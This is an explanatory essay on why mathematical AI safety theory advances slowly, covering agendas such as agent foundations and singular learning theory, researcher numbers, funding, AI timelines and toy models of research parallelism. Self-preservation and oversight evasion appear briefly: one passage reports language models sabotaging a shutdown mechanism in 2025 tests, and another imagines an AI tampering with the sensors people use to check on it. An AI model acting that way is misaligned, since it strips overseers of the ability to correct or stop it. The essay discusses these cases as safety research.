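# Slow Progress, Too Few Researchers and Insecure Funding in the Mathematical Theory of AI Safety

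## The research in question and three claims about what holds it back

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it for problems and adjust the training. A much smaller group starts with mathematics and asks what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a belief or a goal, and when it is possible to prove that an agent will behave well. This mathematical research, called foundational theory here, aims to define and prove things about AI agents in general, before or apart from experiments on particular systems.

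*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that tries to recruit mathematicians to the subject, divides the production of an AI system into five stages: define the behaviour you want, measure it, train for it, test it, and deploy the result. Machine-learning researchers concentrate on training and testing. Foundational theory belongs mostly to defining and measuring, and a mistake there can persist however good the later work is. Levine's example is a system that recommends content and ought to benefit its users. If nobody defines "benefit" and the engineers measure hours on the platform instead, posts that leave people angry or addicted will score well, and the system will pass its tests.

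Vanessa Kosoy, who works independently on a mathematical theory of agents, explained in an interview with Will Petillo around 2024 why researchers shouldn't just wait for failures like that and fix them as they come. She argued that a researcher can measure today's systems and find a trend, but without a theory of what produces the trend, nobody knows where it will stop holding. She compared this to climate science without the physics, where people would have a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature and could argue forever about whether one caused the other. She doesn't want the experiments to stop, but she thinks theory has fallen behind them.

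### Four lines of work

Theorists in this area tend to organise themselves around research agendas, which are stated lines of work with their own problems, methods and assumptions, often started by one person.

Agent foundations is the part of foundational theory that asks what an agent is and how it can reason about a world that contains it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did much of the early work, often with tools from logic. One result, from 2014, concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable,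 then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, and the formal system can prove that this is so. The statement therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. These programs search for proofs of any length. Andrew Critch later gave a version that caps the length, and in 2026 Levine still listed how high the cap has to be as an open problem. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares what the whole effort might deliver to Newton's *Principia* and to the Church–Turing thesis, which fixed what "computable" means. The hope is for a definition of "agent" precise enough that people can work out from it how agents will act and how to build safe ones.

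The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's programme to build a theory of agents from the mathematics of machine learning. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler programs more weight, and acts to maximise its expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because some of those programs never halt and there is no general way to tell which. AIXI also assumes that the world is simpler than the agent, whereas a real agent may have to deal with others as complicated as itself. Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and picks the action with the best worst case. Success would mean a rigorous definition of an aligned agent (one that pursues what people actually want) and algorithms that provably meet it. Kosoy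 would also accept guarantees that rest on conjectures with strong evidence behind them, as cryptographers do. Applying this work to the neural networks that companies build would also require a mathematical theory of deep learning or, failing that, a good analogy between the networks and a simpler algorithm that theorists understand. Kosoy's alternative is to design entirely new algorithms.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is trying to formalise heuristic arguments. A proof about a large neural network would usually be too long to be practical, and tests on samples miss rare failures. Heuristic arguments, which mathematicians have long used, fall between the two. For example, a number near *n* is prime with probability of about 1/log *n*, so if *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability of about 1/(log *n*)². They aren't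 quite independent (if one is odd, so is the other), but an estimate corrected for this agrees very well with actual counts of such pairs. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked for general rules for this kind of reasoning, in which two quantities are presumed independent until someone points out a connection, and the estimate is then revised. With such rules, engineers could use an explanation of how a network works to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, even if that is too rare to show up in testing. They might also detect when a network gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason.

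Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is about which solution a learning process finds. A large network has an enormous number of parameter settings that fit its training data perfectly but give different results on other inputs. Classical statistics penalises a model for each parameter, with a total penalty of (*d*/2) log *n* for *d* parameters and *n* data points. Watanabe proved that when many settings compute the same function, a smaller number λ, the learning coefficient, can replace *d*/2. It measures how quickly the volume of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the required fit becomes closer. For example, if a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its error is *a*²*b*², then every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, and λ is 1/2, as for an ordinary model with one parameter. The expected error on new data is about λ/*n*, which in this case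 is half what the number of parameters would suggest. A successful theory would predict which solution training selects, and so how a network will behave on inputs unlike those it was trained on. But Watanabe's theorem covers idealised Bayesian learning, and Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry governs gradient descent, the method engineers use. Timaeus, a research organisation launched in 2023 to apply the theory to AI safety, hoped to build safety evaluations on it. This research stretches the definition of foundational theory somewhat, because it deals with networks more than agents and its researchers work closely with experiments.

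### Three claims

People in and around this work make three complaints about it, which often arrive together:

1. Progress is slower than researchers expected.
2. The field lacks critical mass, the number of researchers above which a field or group keeps producing results and attracting people without special effort.
3. There are too few secure positions for long-horizon work. A secure position is a paid post that continues for years without depending on early results, and long-horizon work is research that may show nothing publishable or useful for several years.

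Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, made the complaint about speed in December 2020, when he wrote that the institute had made limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about. He was describing one institute's programme, which was largely unpublished and mixed theory with engineering. Expectations for the field as a whole are harder to find, so it is hard to check whether its progress has been slower than expected. More often, people compare progress with the time remaining, which is a different worry because research can go to plan and still finish too late. When Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others launched the non-profit Sequent in June 2026, they wrote that it was unclear whether alignment was on track to be ready by the time superintelligence arrives.

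Outsiders may also misjudge the pace. In *What's next for the field of agent foundations* (Ammann, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up specialised knowledge over long periods. A group that has solved three parts of a problem and is stuck on the fourth can look from outside as if it has made no progress. He adds that plenty of people who claim deep expertise are on the wrong track, so outsiders can't take apparent stagnation as a good sign either.

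Kosoy comes closest to the claim about critical mass, having told Petillo that the main bottleneck was the number of people working on the theory. This is a weaker claim, because a field can have use for more people without being below any threshold. The field is certainly small. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, planned for about 35 people at the March 2026 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. Matt MacDermott, in the 2023 dialogue with Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, draws some encouragement from the small numbers, because if few person-hours have gone into the problem, the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that none exists. The obstacle is not necessarily a lack of interest. The organisers of a November 2025 programme at the University of Sydney reported that many mathematicians want to contribute but have no clear way in.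 Whether more people would speed up the work is a separate question. Nate Soares of MIRI says that researchers' efforts stack when they add up, so that four times the people finish in about a quarter of the time. Serial time, by contrast, is the part of a task that has to happen one step after another, however many people are available.

The complaint about secure positions comes from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. A co-author of a MATS report wrote that even very able newcomers find few mentors, jobs or grants that would let them mature as theoretical researchers. That complaint is mainly about getting started. For someone already in the field, the more pressing concern may be runway, meaning how long a researcher or group can continue on money already in hand.

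A lot of money has arrived since. Sequent, now called Resolution, reported a $160 million grant in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners put together £27 million for alignment research and chose their first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. Neither sum is for theory alone, and a large grant does not guarantee researchers secure positions. Resolution began with a single funder, and Murfet, one of its founders, had earlier given up a tenured university post to work on singular learning theory for alignment.

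Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Progress could be disappointing even in a field with hundreds of researchers in permanent jobs, if the mathematics is hard or nobody yet knows the right questions. A field could have generous long-term funding and still not find enough people able to do the work. It could also have enough people, but with all of them on one-year grants and choosing problems they can finish in a year. More money would help in some of these situations and do almost nothing in others.

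### The deadline

Unlike most mathematics, foundational theory for AI safety has a deadline, because it has to be ready before people build the systems it is about. *My research agenda in agent foundations* argues for theory on the grounds that there may be only one chance to build a powerful AI that is safe. Kosoy similarly argues that trial and error works well for today's faults but stops working once a failure could kill everyone. MIRI has turned from theory to policy and public outreach because its leaders think too little time remains.

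As of late 2026, informed estimates of how much time remains differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the short end of that range. In its November 10 update (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*), all of its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. The group's simple extrapolations put the arrival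 of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

Others moved in the same direction but not so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating the fastest scenario as the baseline. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the slowest progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mostly about how likely it is that a feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI research, will fit years of progress into months without more computing hardware. Erdil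 gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

These forecasts are not all of the same event, so one can't simply average them, but the differences between them matter a great deal in practice. A student who begins a doctorate now and finishes in five years would have about nine years of research left before Erdil's median date. If the AI Futures Project is right, the same student would still be taking courses when the event it forecasts happens. Even 2040 is sooner than Kosoy assumed around 2024, when she thought dangerous AI was still "multiple decades" away. However, the AI progress that brings the deadline closer may also speed up the theory. Resolution is counting on this, and its founders say the best current systems can already make nontrivial theoretical progress.

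### What could count as evidence

Arguments and formal models are the easiest evidence to produce. They can show what would have to be true for more researchers to help, for instance about how much of the work must be done in sequence, but checking whether it is true requires the records of actual groups. An institute that had money and staff for years and still made little progress would be evidence against the idea that a shortage of researchers and funding is the whole explanation. But there are only a few such groups, and one that fails may have picked the wrong problem.

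Counts of researchers, applicants and grants are directly relevant to the claims about critical mass and secure positions. They can show that a field is small or its grants short, but not that either slows it down. The time mathematicians have spent on comparable problems gives a baseline. If important definitions and theorems usually take decades even in large fields with tenured staff, slow progress in this one needs no special explanation.

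The best evidence about cause and effect comes from studies of scientists in other fields. Some of these studies use natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes some people's circumstances but not others', so that the two groups can be compared. For example, if a political upheaval cost one mathematics department half its members and left a similar department intact, comparing the two could show how losing colleagues affects the people who remain. But this evidence comes from established subjects, where people already agree on what the problems are, while researchers in agent foundations still disagree about that.

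## Arguments for why the theory advances slowly

Theorists attribute the slow pace partly to disagreement about what the problems are, since nobody can prove anything about agents without first deciding what an agent is. Others blame the lack of experiments, the way the field rewards its researchers, or expectations that were too high. Some critics think the approach is wrong.

### Finding the definitions

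Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, places the research between mathematics and science. Mathematicians may study any consistent set of axioms, whether or not they describe something real, while scientists look for theories that explain what they observe. Altair wants to explain a real phenomenon, agents, by almost purely mathematical means, but doesn't yet know which mathematical objects to use. The daily work is reading mathematics books, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems, and most of what comes before a theorem is discarded. After a little over three years, Altair had no theory that made strong claims and wouldn't have been surprised to need a few more years.

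Proving theorems is much easier when exact definitions already exist. Researchers studying programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma could start proving results immediately, because logicians had already defined provability precisely and game theorists had done the same for the dilemma. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a "corrigible" agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off.

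People often call agent foundations pre-paradigmatic, but it isn't clear what a paradigm would be in a subject so close to mathematics. Altair and a co-author who signs as Elizabeth suggest that a paradigm might just be a set of methods that people agree solve problems. They considered studying how chaos theory acquired its paradigm, because Altair thinks the two subjects are alike in this respect.

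Altair's model of success is the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing had defined computation in 1936, people could work out a great deal about computers without building any, and much of the theory of quantum computing also came before the machines. Altair thinks that Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have found the definition in the nineteenth century if they had believed the world depended on it. If agents are like computation, one should expect a long search that looks like stagnation, followed by rapid progress.

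I would be easier to accept this comparison if Turing had been in the same position, but he wasn't.

Researchers in agent foundations have no agreed problem for testing whether they have defined "agent" correctly. Turing defined "procedure" in order to solve a specific problem. David Hilbert had asked for a procedure to decide whether any given statement of logic is provable, and to show that none exists, Turing had to say exactly what a procedure is. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to build better computers, but readers objected that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics.

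Computation may also be a special case. An anonymous critic in the discussion of Altair's post argued that it is unusually easy to formalise, and that many other ideas make intuitive sense but have never turned into neat mathematics. The critic quoted the researcher Richard Ngo in support, but Ngo replied that he now largely held the view he used to criticise. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, suggested that agents might be more like the complex systems that biologists study, where people can prove some neat things but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. In that case, theorists might spend decades finding a definition that settles very little.

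### Working without experiments

A proof shows that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition fits the thing it is supposed to describe. In most sciences, researchers find that out by experiment. Altair sees no use for experiments at this stage because powerful agents don't exist, building one to study it would be too dangerous, and existing AI models don't yet show the phenomenon in question. Altair also believes that people already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it.

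Nate Showell, replying to Altair, compared agent foundations to string theory, borrowing the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticisms of string theory. String theorists study scales and moments in the early universe that experiments can't reach. Showell sees agent foundations as the study of idealised superintelligent systems, which nobody can test either. String theorists do have known particles to work with, and agent foundations researchers have humans and existing AI, but Showell thinks both groups mostly adjust their models to fit these examples and don't predict anything new about them. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect to run experiments one day.

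Altair answered that the aim is a general theory of agency, which should make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see some of these predictions, and replied that Altair had described the goal and not the method. String theorists also want to explain ordinary particles, but they do it by reasoning about extreme energies, and Showell thought agent foundations researchers reason about extreme intelligence in the same way.

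Cole Wyeth offered an example of a real test of an idea from this kind of theory. AIXI weights programs by simplicity, and the same weighting gives a universal method of predicting sequences. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well on sequences from this universal source without extra training, and apparently they do. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and it concerns prediction, not goals or safety. Altair also rejected Showell's description of the method, saying that most work in the area doesn't reason about idealised superintelligent systems, though some does.

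Altair's two statements are in some tension, because it is odd to expect the theory to make predictions about existing models if they don't show the phenomenon. The statements are compatible if a finished theory would also cover weak or partial agents, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to know now whether an unfinished theory is on the right track. Someone with the wrong definition could keep proving correct theorems about it for years.

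Critics and defenders of this work both want its theories tested eventually, but they disagree about how much theory a science can safely build first. The commenter aysja pointed out that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines all came from mathematical or philosophical thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The anonymous critic answered that such ideas survived because scientists later tested them and threw out the mistaken ones. Altair expects to do the same once there is a theory to test, and says that checking assumptions against reality is already part of the work.

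### How people end up on easier problems

John Wentworth, who also does theoretical alignment research, blames slow progress more on the field than on the difficulty of the subject. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed she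 had nothing to show. Bob gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and receives more funding. His funders can easily see the results, but they can't easily measure whether they make anyone safer. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people who remain will be working on easier problems.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be, even if nobody is foolish or dishonest. Suppose 100 people join each year, half to work on hard problems and half on easier ones, and that 60% of the first group and 10% of the second leave every year. After the tenth intake, about 83 people would be working on the hard problems and 326 on the easier ones. The hard group would have almost stopped growing after the fourth intake, and only about five of its members would have three or more years' experience.

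Wentworth thinks discouragement also happens faster than this, in a researcher's own thoughts. Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so nobody would see the failure or be able to train against it. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't rely on the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and returns to something easier. She may later justify this by saying that the simplified problem is a useful step, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. More often she doesn't need a justification, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

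He adds that an AI company's chief executive who wants to build powerful systems quickly will tend to adopt whichever safety theory permits that. Wentworth also thinks too many newcomers come from student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and lack the technical background to make progress. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

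The selection argument is plausible, but Wentworth gives no figures for how many people start on hard problems and leave. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and acknowledges that selection would work the same way if the easier problems were the right ones. Alice might be right to leave. The story about Carol is even harder to test, because Wentworth treats the reasons researchers give as rationalisations. One later reviewer called this armchair psychologising and argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for tractable problems. The reviewer also said that the field was growing every year, including many agent foundations approaches. That isn't a decisive objection, because the group working on hard problems in the example above also grows for a few years.

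Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel called Wentworth's blanket dismissal of mainstream work unfair and uninformed, although he had helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised. He shares some of Wentworth's worries and thinks theory is neglected and possibly crucial. But he defended research on debate, tools that pick out meaningful features inside neural networks, and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which may influence policy more than a long theoretical essay does. He also expects any successful theory to depend on ordinary experiments with deep learning, and argued that dismissing the people who do them makes it harder to win support for theory.

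If Wentworth is right about selection, funders can counter it by paying people through years without results, though that wouldn't help Carol, who gives up within seconds.

### Whether people expected too much

Some of the disappointment may come from the forecasts. The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979, is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on university students. In four of their five experiments, students predicted when they would finish a task of their own:

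| Task | Students | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 37 | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic task planned for the coming week | 97 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 78 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 78 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer exercise, no special instructions | 41 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
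| Computer exercise, after recalling past work | 42 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Computer exercise, after linking past work to this task | 40 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

The average times for the theses and other self-chosen tasks exclude those still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking, so the true delays were longer. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half had finished by that date. When students thought aloud, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans and only 7% about past experience. Reminding them of past experience removed their optimism only when they also had to describe how the new task might go the way earlier ones had. Their predictions were then as likely to be too late as too early, but individually no more accurate.

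In the fifth experiment, 123 other students predicted when the people in the group without special instructions would finish. They were too pessimistic by an average of 1.7 days.

*Self-regulation of time*, a later work, notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally overestimate or underestimate how long tasks take, and that predicting a finishing date is different from predicting hours of work. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) asked nine surgeons for time estimates over 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3%, but not the time for the operation itself. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* sets out a rival explanation, that people may predict badly because they misremember how long things took before.

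Research work seems to show a similar bias, though the evidence is thin. In the light-hearted paper *“I’ll Finish It This Week” And Other Lies*, Brauer (2021) analysed 559 tasks that eight postdocs and students had each meant to finish within a week. They finished 53% on time, and the tasks took on average 1.7 times as many hours as expected. Coding and writing went worst, and one coding task took 31 weeks. The postdocs predicted little better than the students.

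These results apply only partly to mathematical theory. A five-year programme that took 1.7 times as long as planned would last eight and a half years, which is a serious overrun but does not explain why there are no agreed definitions after a decade. The students also knew how to do their tasks. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* points out that the usual account of the planning fallacy assumes people have relevant past experience and ignore it. Someone trying to define agency for the first time has little such experience, and the record of how long other mathematical problems took may be a better guide than students' essays.

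Forecasts for a long programme can also be wrong without any psychological bias. Suppose a theory needs ten results, one after another, and each independently has an 80% chance of taking one year and a 20% chance of taking six. Each result will most likely take one year, so a planner might allow ten years. The expected total is twenty years, and the chance of finishing in ten is about 11%.

Theorists have published few forecasts with dates attached, so it is hard to tell how much of the disappointment comes from bad forecasts. When MIRI admitted limited progress in 2020, for which its leaders had their own explanations, it did not compare its results with a published timetable. As the experiment with observers suggests, the planning fallacy would be a poor explanation if outsiders with no stake in the work had also expected faster progress.

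### Whether the theory is about the wrong thing

All of these explanations are consistent with the theory being worth waiting for. The opposing view is that the theory has progressed slowly because its approach is wrong or has little to do with the neural networks that companies train.

The anonymous critic of Altair's post, who doesn't work in AI safety, makes this case at length. Researchers developed the main ideas of agent foundations well before large language models, and meant them to apply to any architecture, training method or data. The critic thinks models that general will probably miss what matters about the first really powerful systems. The critic adds that elegant mathematical theories far outnumber true ones, and that people remember the few that turned out to be useful. Humans and some current AI systems are fairly intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and the AI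 systems are easy to experiment on. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic sees little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. It isn't clear how far such an AI will behave like an agent, and the critic doesn't see how anyone could settle that without new data.

The history of AI gives this view some support. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how older systems built on explicit rules were easy to understand but failed outside narrow settings, while deep learning succeeded with little theory behind it. Classical intuitions suggested that very large models would generalise poorly and that training would get stuck on bad solutions, but neither happened in the way people expected. Researchers have the complete mathematical specification of a neural network, which physicists never have for the objects they study, but the network may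 have trillions of parameters and learn from data too messy for clean assumptions. If theorists struggle to predict the behaviour of networks they can inspect, it is reasonable to doubt that they can predict the behaviour of agents in general.

Nguyen nevertheless thinks alignment is different. Engineers can make a system more capable by measuring its performance and improving it, but a good score doesn't show that the system will pursue the intended goals outside its training conditions. Nguyen argues that showing this requires clear concepts and scientific understanding. This is a good argument for some kind of theory, but it doesn't show that agent foundations is the right kind. Nguyen's own examples of theories that extrapolate well are about neural networks: mathematical models of extremely wide networks, and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more data and computation.

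Defenders of foundational theory also argue that theorists identified, years in advance, many of the problems that experimenters now study in machine-learning systems. For example, researchers at MIRI were writing by 2015 about why an AI with a goal might resist being switched off, and in 2025 experimenters reported language models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in some tests. The defenders accept that such connections may be more conceptual than direct. The early work raised the question of shutdown, but experimenters didn't need a finished theory of agents to investigate it. This record therefore supports paying some people to think about systems that don't exist yet, but it is weaker evidence that their theorems will ever apply to real ones.

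A more direct defence is that experimenters need definitions too. Someone looking for deception inside a neural network has to know what counts as deception, since activity related to it might only mean that the network is representing another agent's deception. Studying language models specifically could make deception easier to define, but experimenters would still need a definition.

The charge of irrelevance also applies to some agendas more than others. Singular learning theory and ARC's heuristic arguments deal with trained networks, so experimenters can check at least some of their claims now. Kosoy can answer that her programme may lead to new algorithms, though developers would have to be willing to use them. The charge applies most to agent foundations, because its researchers are looking for a theory that holds for any agent and can't yet say how a trained network would fit into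 it.

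## Models of whether more researchers would speed it up

Nate Soares thinks that hiring more alignment researchers would speed up the theory less than one might expect, because their efforts don't combine. In his experience, whenever someone arrives with the skill and drive to lead research, they set off in a new direction. He thinks that Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gain nothing from each other's programmes, that adding John Wentworth didn't really speed up either of them, and that Vanessa Kosoy's work doesn't overlap with any of the others'.

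Leaders do sometimes find one or two people who see the problem as they do. Soares guesses that a leader could work about twice as fast with their help and with others handling the administration. He has also tried several ways of getting potential research leaders to take their research in the same direction. None worked, though he says someone else might succeed. He doesn't think anyone is doing anything wrong. There are a huge number of possible approaches, few people have an intuition that leads anywhere promising, and their intuitions tend to differ.

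### If every path takes 30 years

Soares illustrates the problem with a model he admits is crude, in which every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. He adds that real paths have different lengths, so extra people should help at least a little.

How much they help depends on how different the lengths are. Suppose ten paths start together and their lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years. The average path still takes 30 years, but the shortest of the ten takes only about 22 on average. If the lengths instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30, in which short paths are common and a few are extremely long, the first of the ten finishes after about 3 years on average. That is as good as perfect stacking. The same calculation for other numbers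 of paths gives these averages:

| Length of one path | 1 path | 4 paths | 10 paths | 40 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Evenly spread between 20 and 40 years | 30 | 24 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| 15 years, plus an exponential delay averaging 15 | 30 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| Exponential, averaging 30 years | 30 | 7.5 | 3 | 0.75 |

The exponential case is too optimistic. It implies that a researcher who has spent 20 years on a path is no closer to finishing than one who started this morning, and that 40 beginners would on average have a solution in nine months. More plausibly, every path needs some minimum amount of study, and any further time depends on luck, as in the third row. Extra paths then remove most of the delay caused by bad luck, but they don't shorten the minimum.

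The difference matters most when there is a deadline. About 14 years remain until 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation. If paths take between 20 and 40 years, nobody starting now will finish by then, however many leaders there are. In the exponential case, one leader has a 37% chance of finishing in time, and with ten leaders there is a 99% chance that at least one will.

All of these versions share Soares's assumption that every path leads to a solution. If most paths don't, more leaders can raise the chance of a solution without saving any time. For example, if each path takes 30 years and has an independent 10% chance of working, ten paths have a 65% chance of producing at least one solution. Later researchers may also save time by reading about the dead ends.

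Soares's guess about helpers deserves more attention than it usually gets in the toy model. Doubling one leader's speed cuts a 30-year path to 15 years, which is better than starting nine rival paths in the evenly spread case. So even if leaders' efforts never add together, a field might gain a lot from people willing to work on someone else's ideas.

Historians could replace these invented lengths with real ones by recording how long comparable research programmes took. They would have to include failed programmes, because a list of famous successes would omit most of the long paths and all of the hopeless ones.

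### Work that people must do in order

Even people who agree on a direction can't always work at the same time. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the most that extra workers can achieve. Let *s* be the fraction of a job that consists of steps that must follow one another, and let *n* be the number of workers. The sequential part takes as long as before and the rest takes 1/*n* as long, so

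speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If half the work is sequential and a team grows from one person to four, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. A 30-year project would take about 19 years. Adding more people could never double the speed, so the project would always take more than 15 years.

This leaves out the time people spend explaining their work to each other. Suppose that each person after the first adds 2% of the original time in meetings, corrections and so on. With half the work still sequential, the best team has five people and is about 1.5 times as fast as one person. A team of 25 is no faster than someone working alone.

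In another simplified model, Soares supposes that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. Forty people could complete all of this in 25 years, 40 times as fast as one person. Speed would rise in proportion to the number of people up to that point, but a forty-first would make no difference. If the forty started now, they would finish in about 2051. A large speed-up therefore doesn't guarantee meeting a deadline, and the length of the longest piece matters more.

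The sequential part isn't necessarily fixed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or the means to divide, coordinate and combine it. In its example, engineers who want a more productive robot factory have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times. Adding engineers can't remove those rounds, but an accurate simulator would let them run many tests at once.

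A good definition may do for mathematicians what the simulator does for engineers. Once people agree on exactly what they are trying to prove, they can divide up the conjectures, and a computer proof checker allows them to use a stranger's theorem without going through the proof. Before that, they may all be waiting for the same idea. So *s* could be close to 1 while theorists are still looking for a definition of "agent", and much lower afterwards. If so, a field that hired a hundred people to prove theorems now would get little from most of them, and one that had nobody to hire when the definition arrived would waste the opportunity. (Teams of AI agents would face the same limit, although they might get through each step faster.)

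One could estimate *s* by taking a finished theory, tracing which results depended on which, and adding up the time along the longest chain. The estimate would probably be too high, since mathematicians may have done things one after another only because there were so few of them.

### Pooling ideas

*Adding cooks to the broth*, a blog post on the mathematics of research teams, gives a model more favourable to adding researchers. A project needs *k* key ideas. Each researcher has such ideas at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and everybody's ideas count towards the total. The number of ideas that *N* researchers have in *y* years follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*Ny*, and the project succeeds if that number reaches *k*.

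If a project needs ten ideas within ten years and each person finds an average of 0.09 a year, one person's chance of success is about 1 in 20 million. Five people have a 2% chance, ten have about 40% and twenty have 98%. Doubling the team again adds less than two percentage points. This pattern looks like a critical mass, although nothing special happens when any particular person joins. The post concludes that extra people are worth most when a project will probably fail, and that a project already likely to succeed may need better management instead.

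In this model, doubling the number of researchers halves the time needed, because the model assumes that ideas arrive independently, no two people have the same idea, and larger teams have no extra overhead. It also sets no minimum time, so a large enough team would finish almost immediately. The post acknowledges that some ideas may depend on earlier ones and that larger teams may have overhead.

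The number of new ideas cannot keep growing in proportion to the number of researchers forever. Slate Star Codex, a blog, gives a hypothetical example: if ten founders of psychology had made ten revolutionary discoveries in one generation, nobody would expect today's 100,000 or so experimental psychologists to make 100,000. The blog argues that we should by default expect constant progress from exponentially growing numbers of researchers. This is a good reason not to extend the pooling model to very large fields, but a weaker reason not to apply it to a field whose specialist conference was planned for 35 people.

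Soares and the founders of Resolution disagree about whether theorists can pool their ideas at all. Resolution expects partial successes in one line of research to fill gaps in another. Singular learning theory might show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check) might supply that aim. A scalable oversight method such as debate could be safe in theory but useless if training never reaches the safe outcome, and learning theory might show whether it does. The founders think researchers easily miss these connections when they work in different organisations. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they'll have only a handful of chances to find them.

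If the founders are right, dividing the work could save a lot of time. Suppose a solution has two halves, each needing 15 years. Two groups that each work on the whole solution will take 30 years, but they will finish in 15 if each takes one half. However, somebody has to know in advance that the halves will fit together, and Soares complains that they don't.

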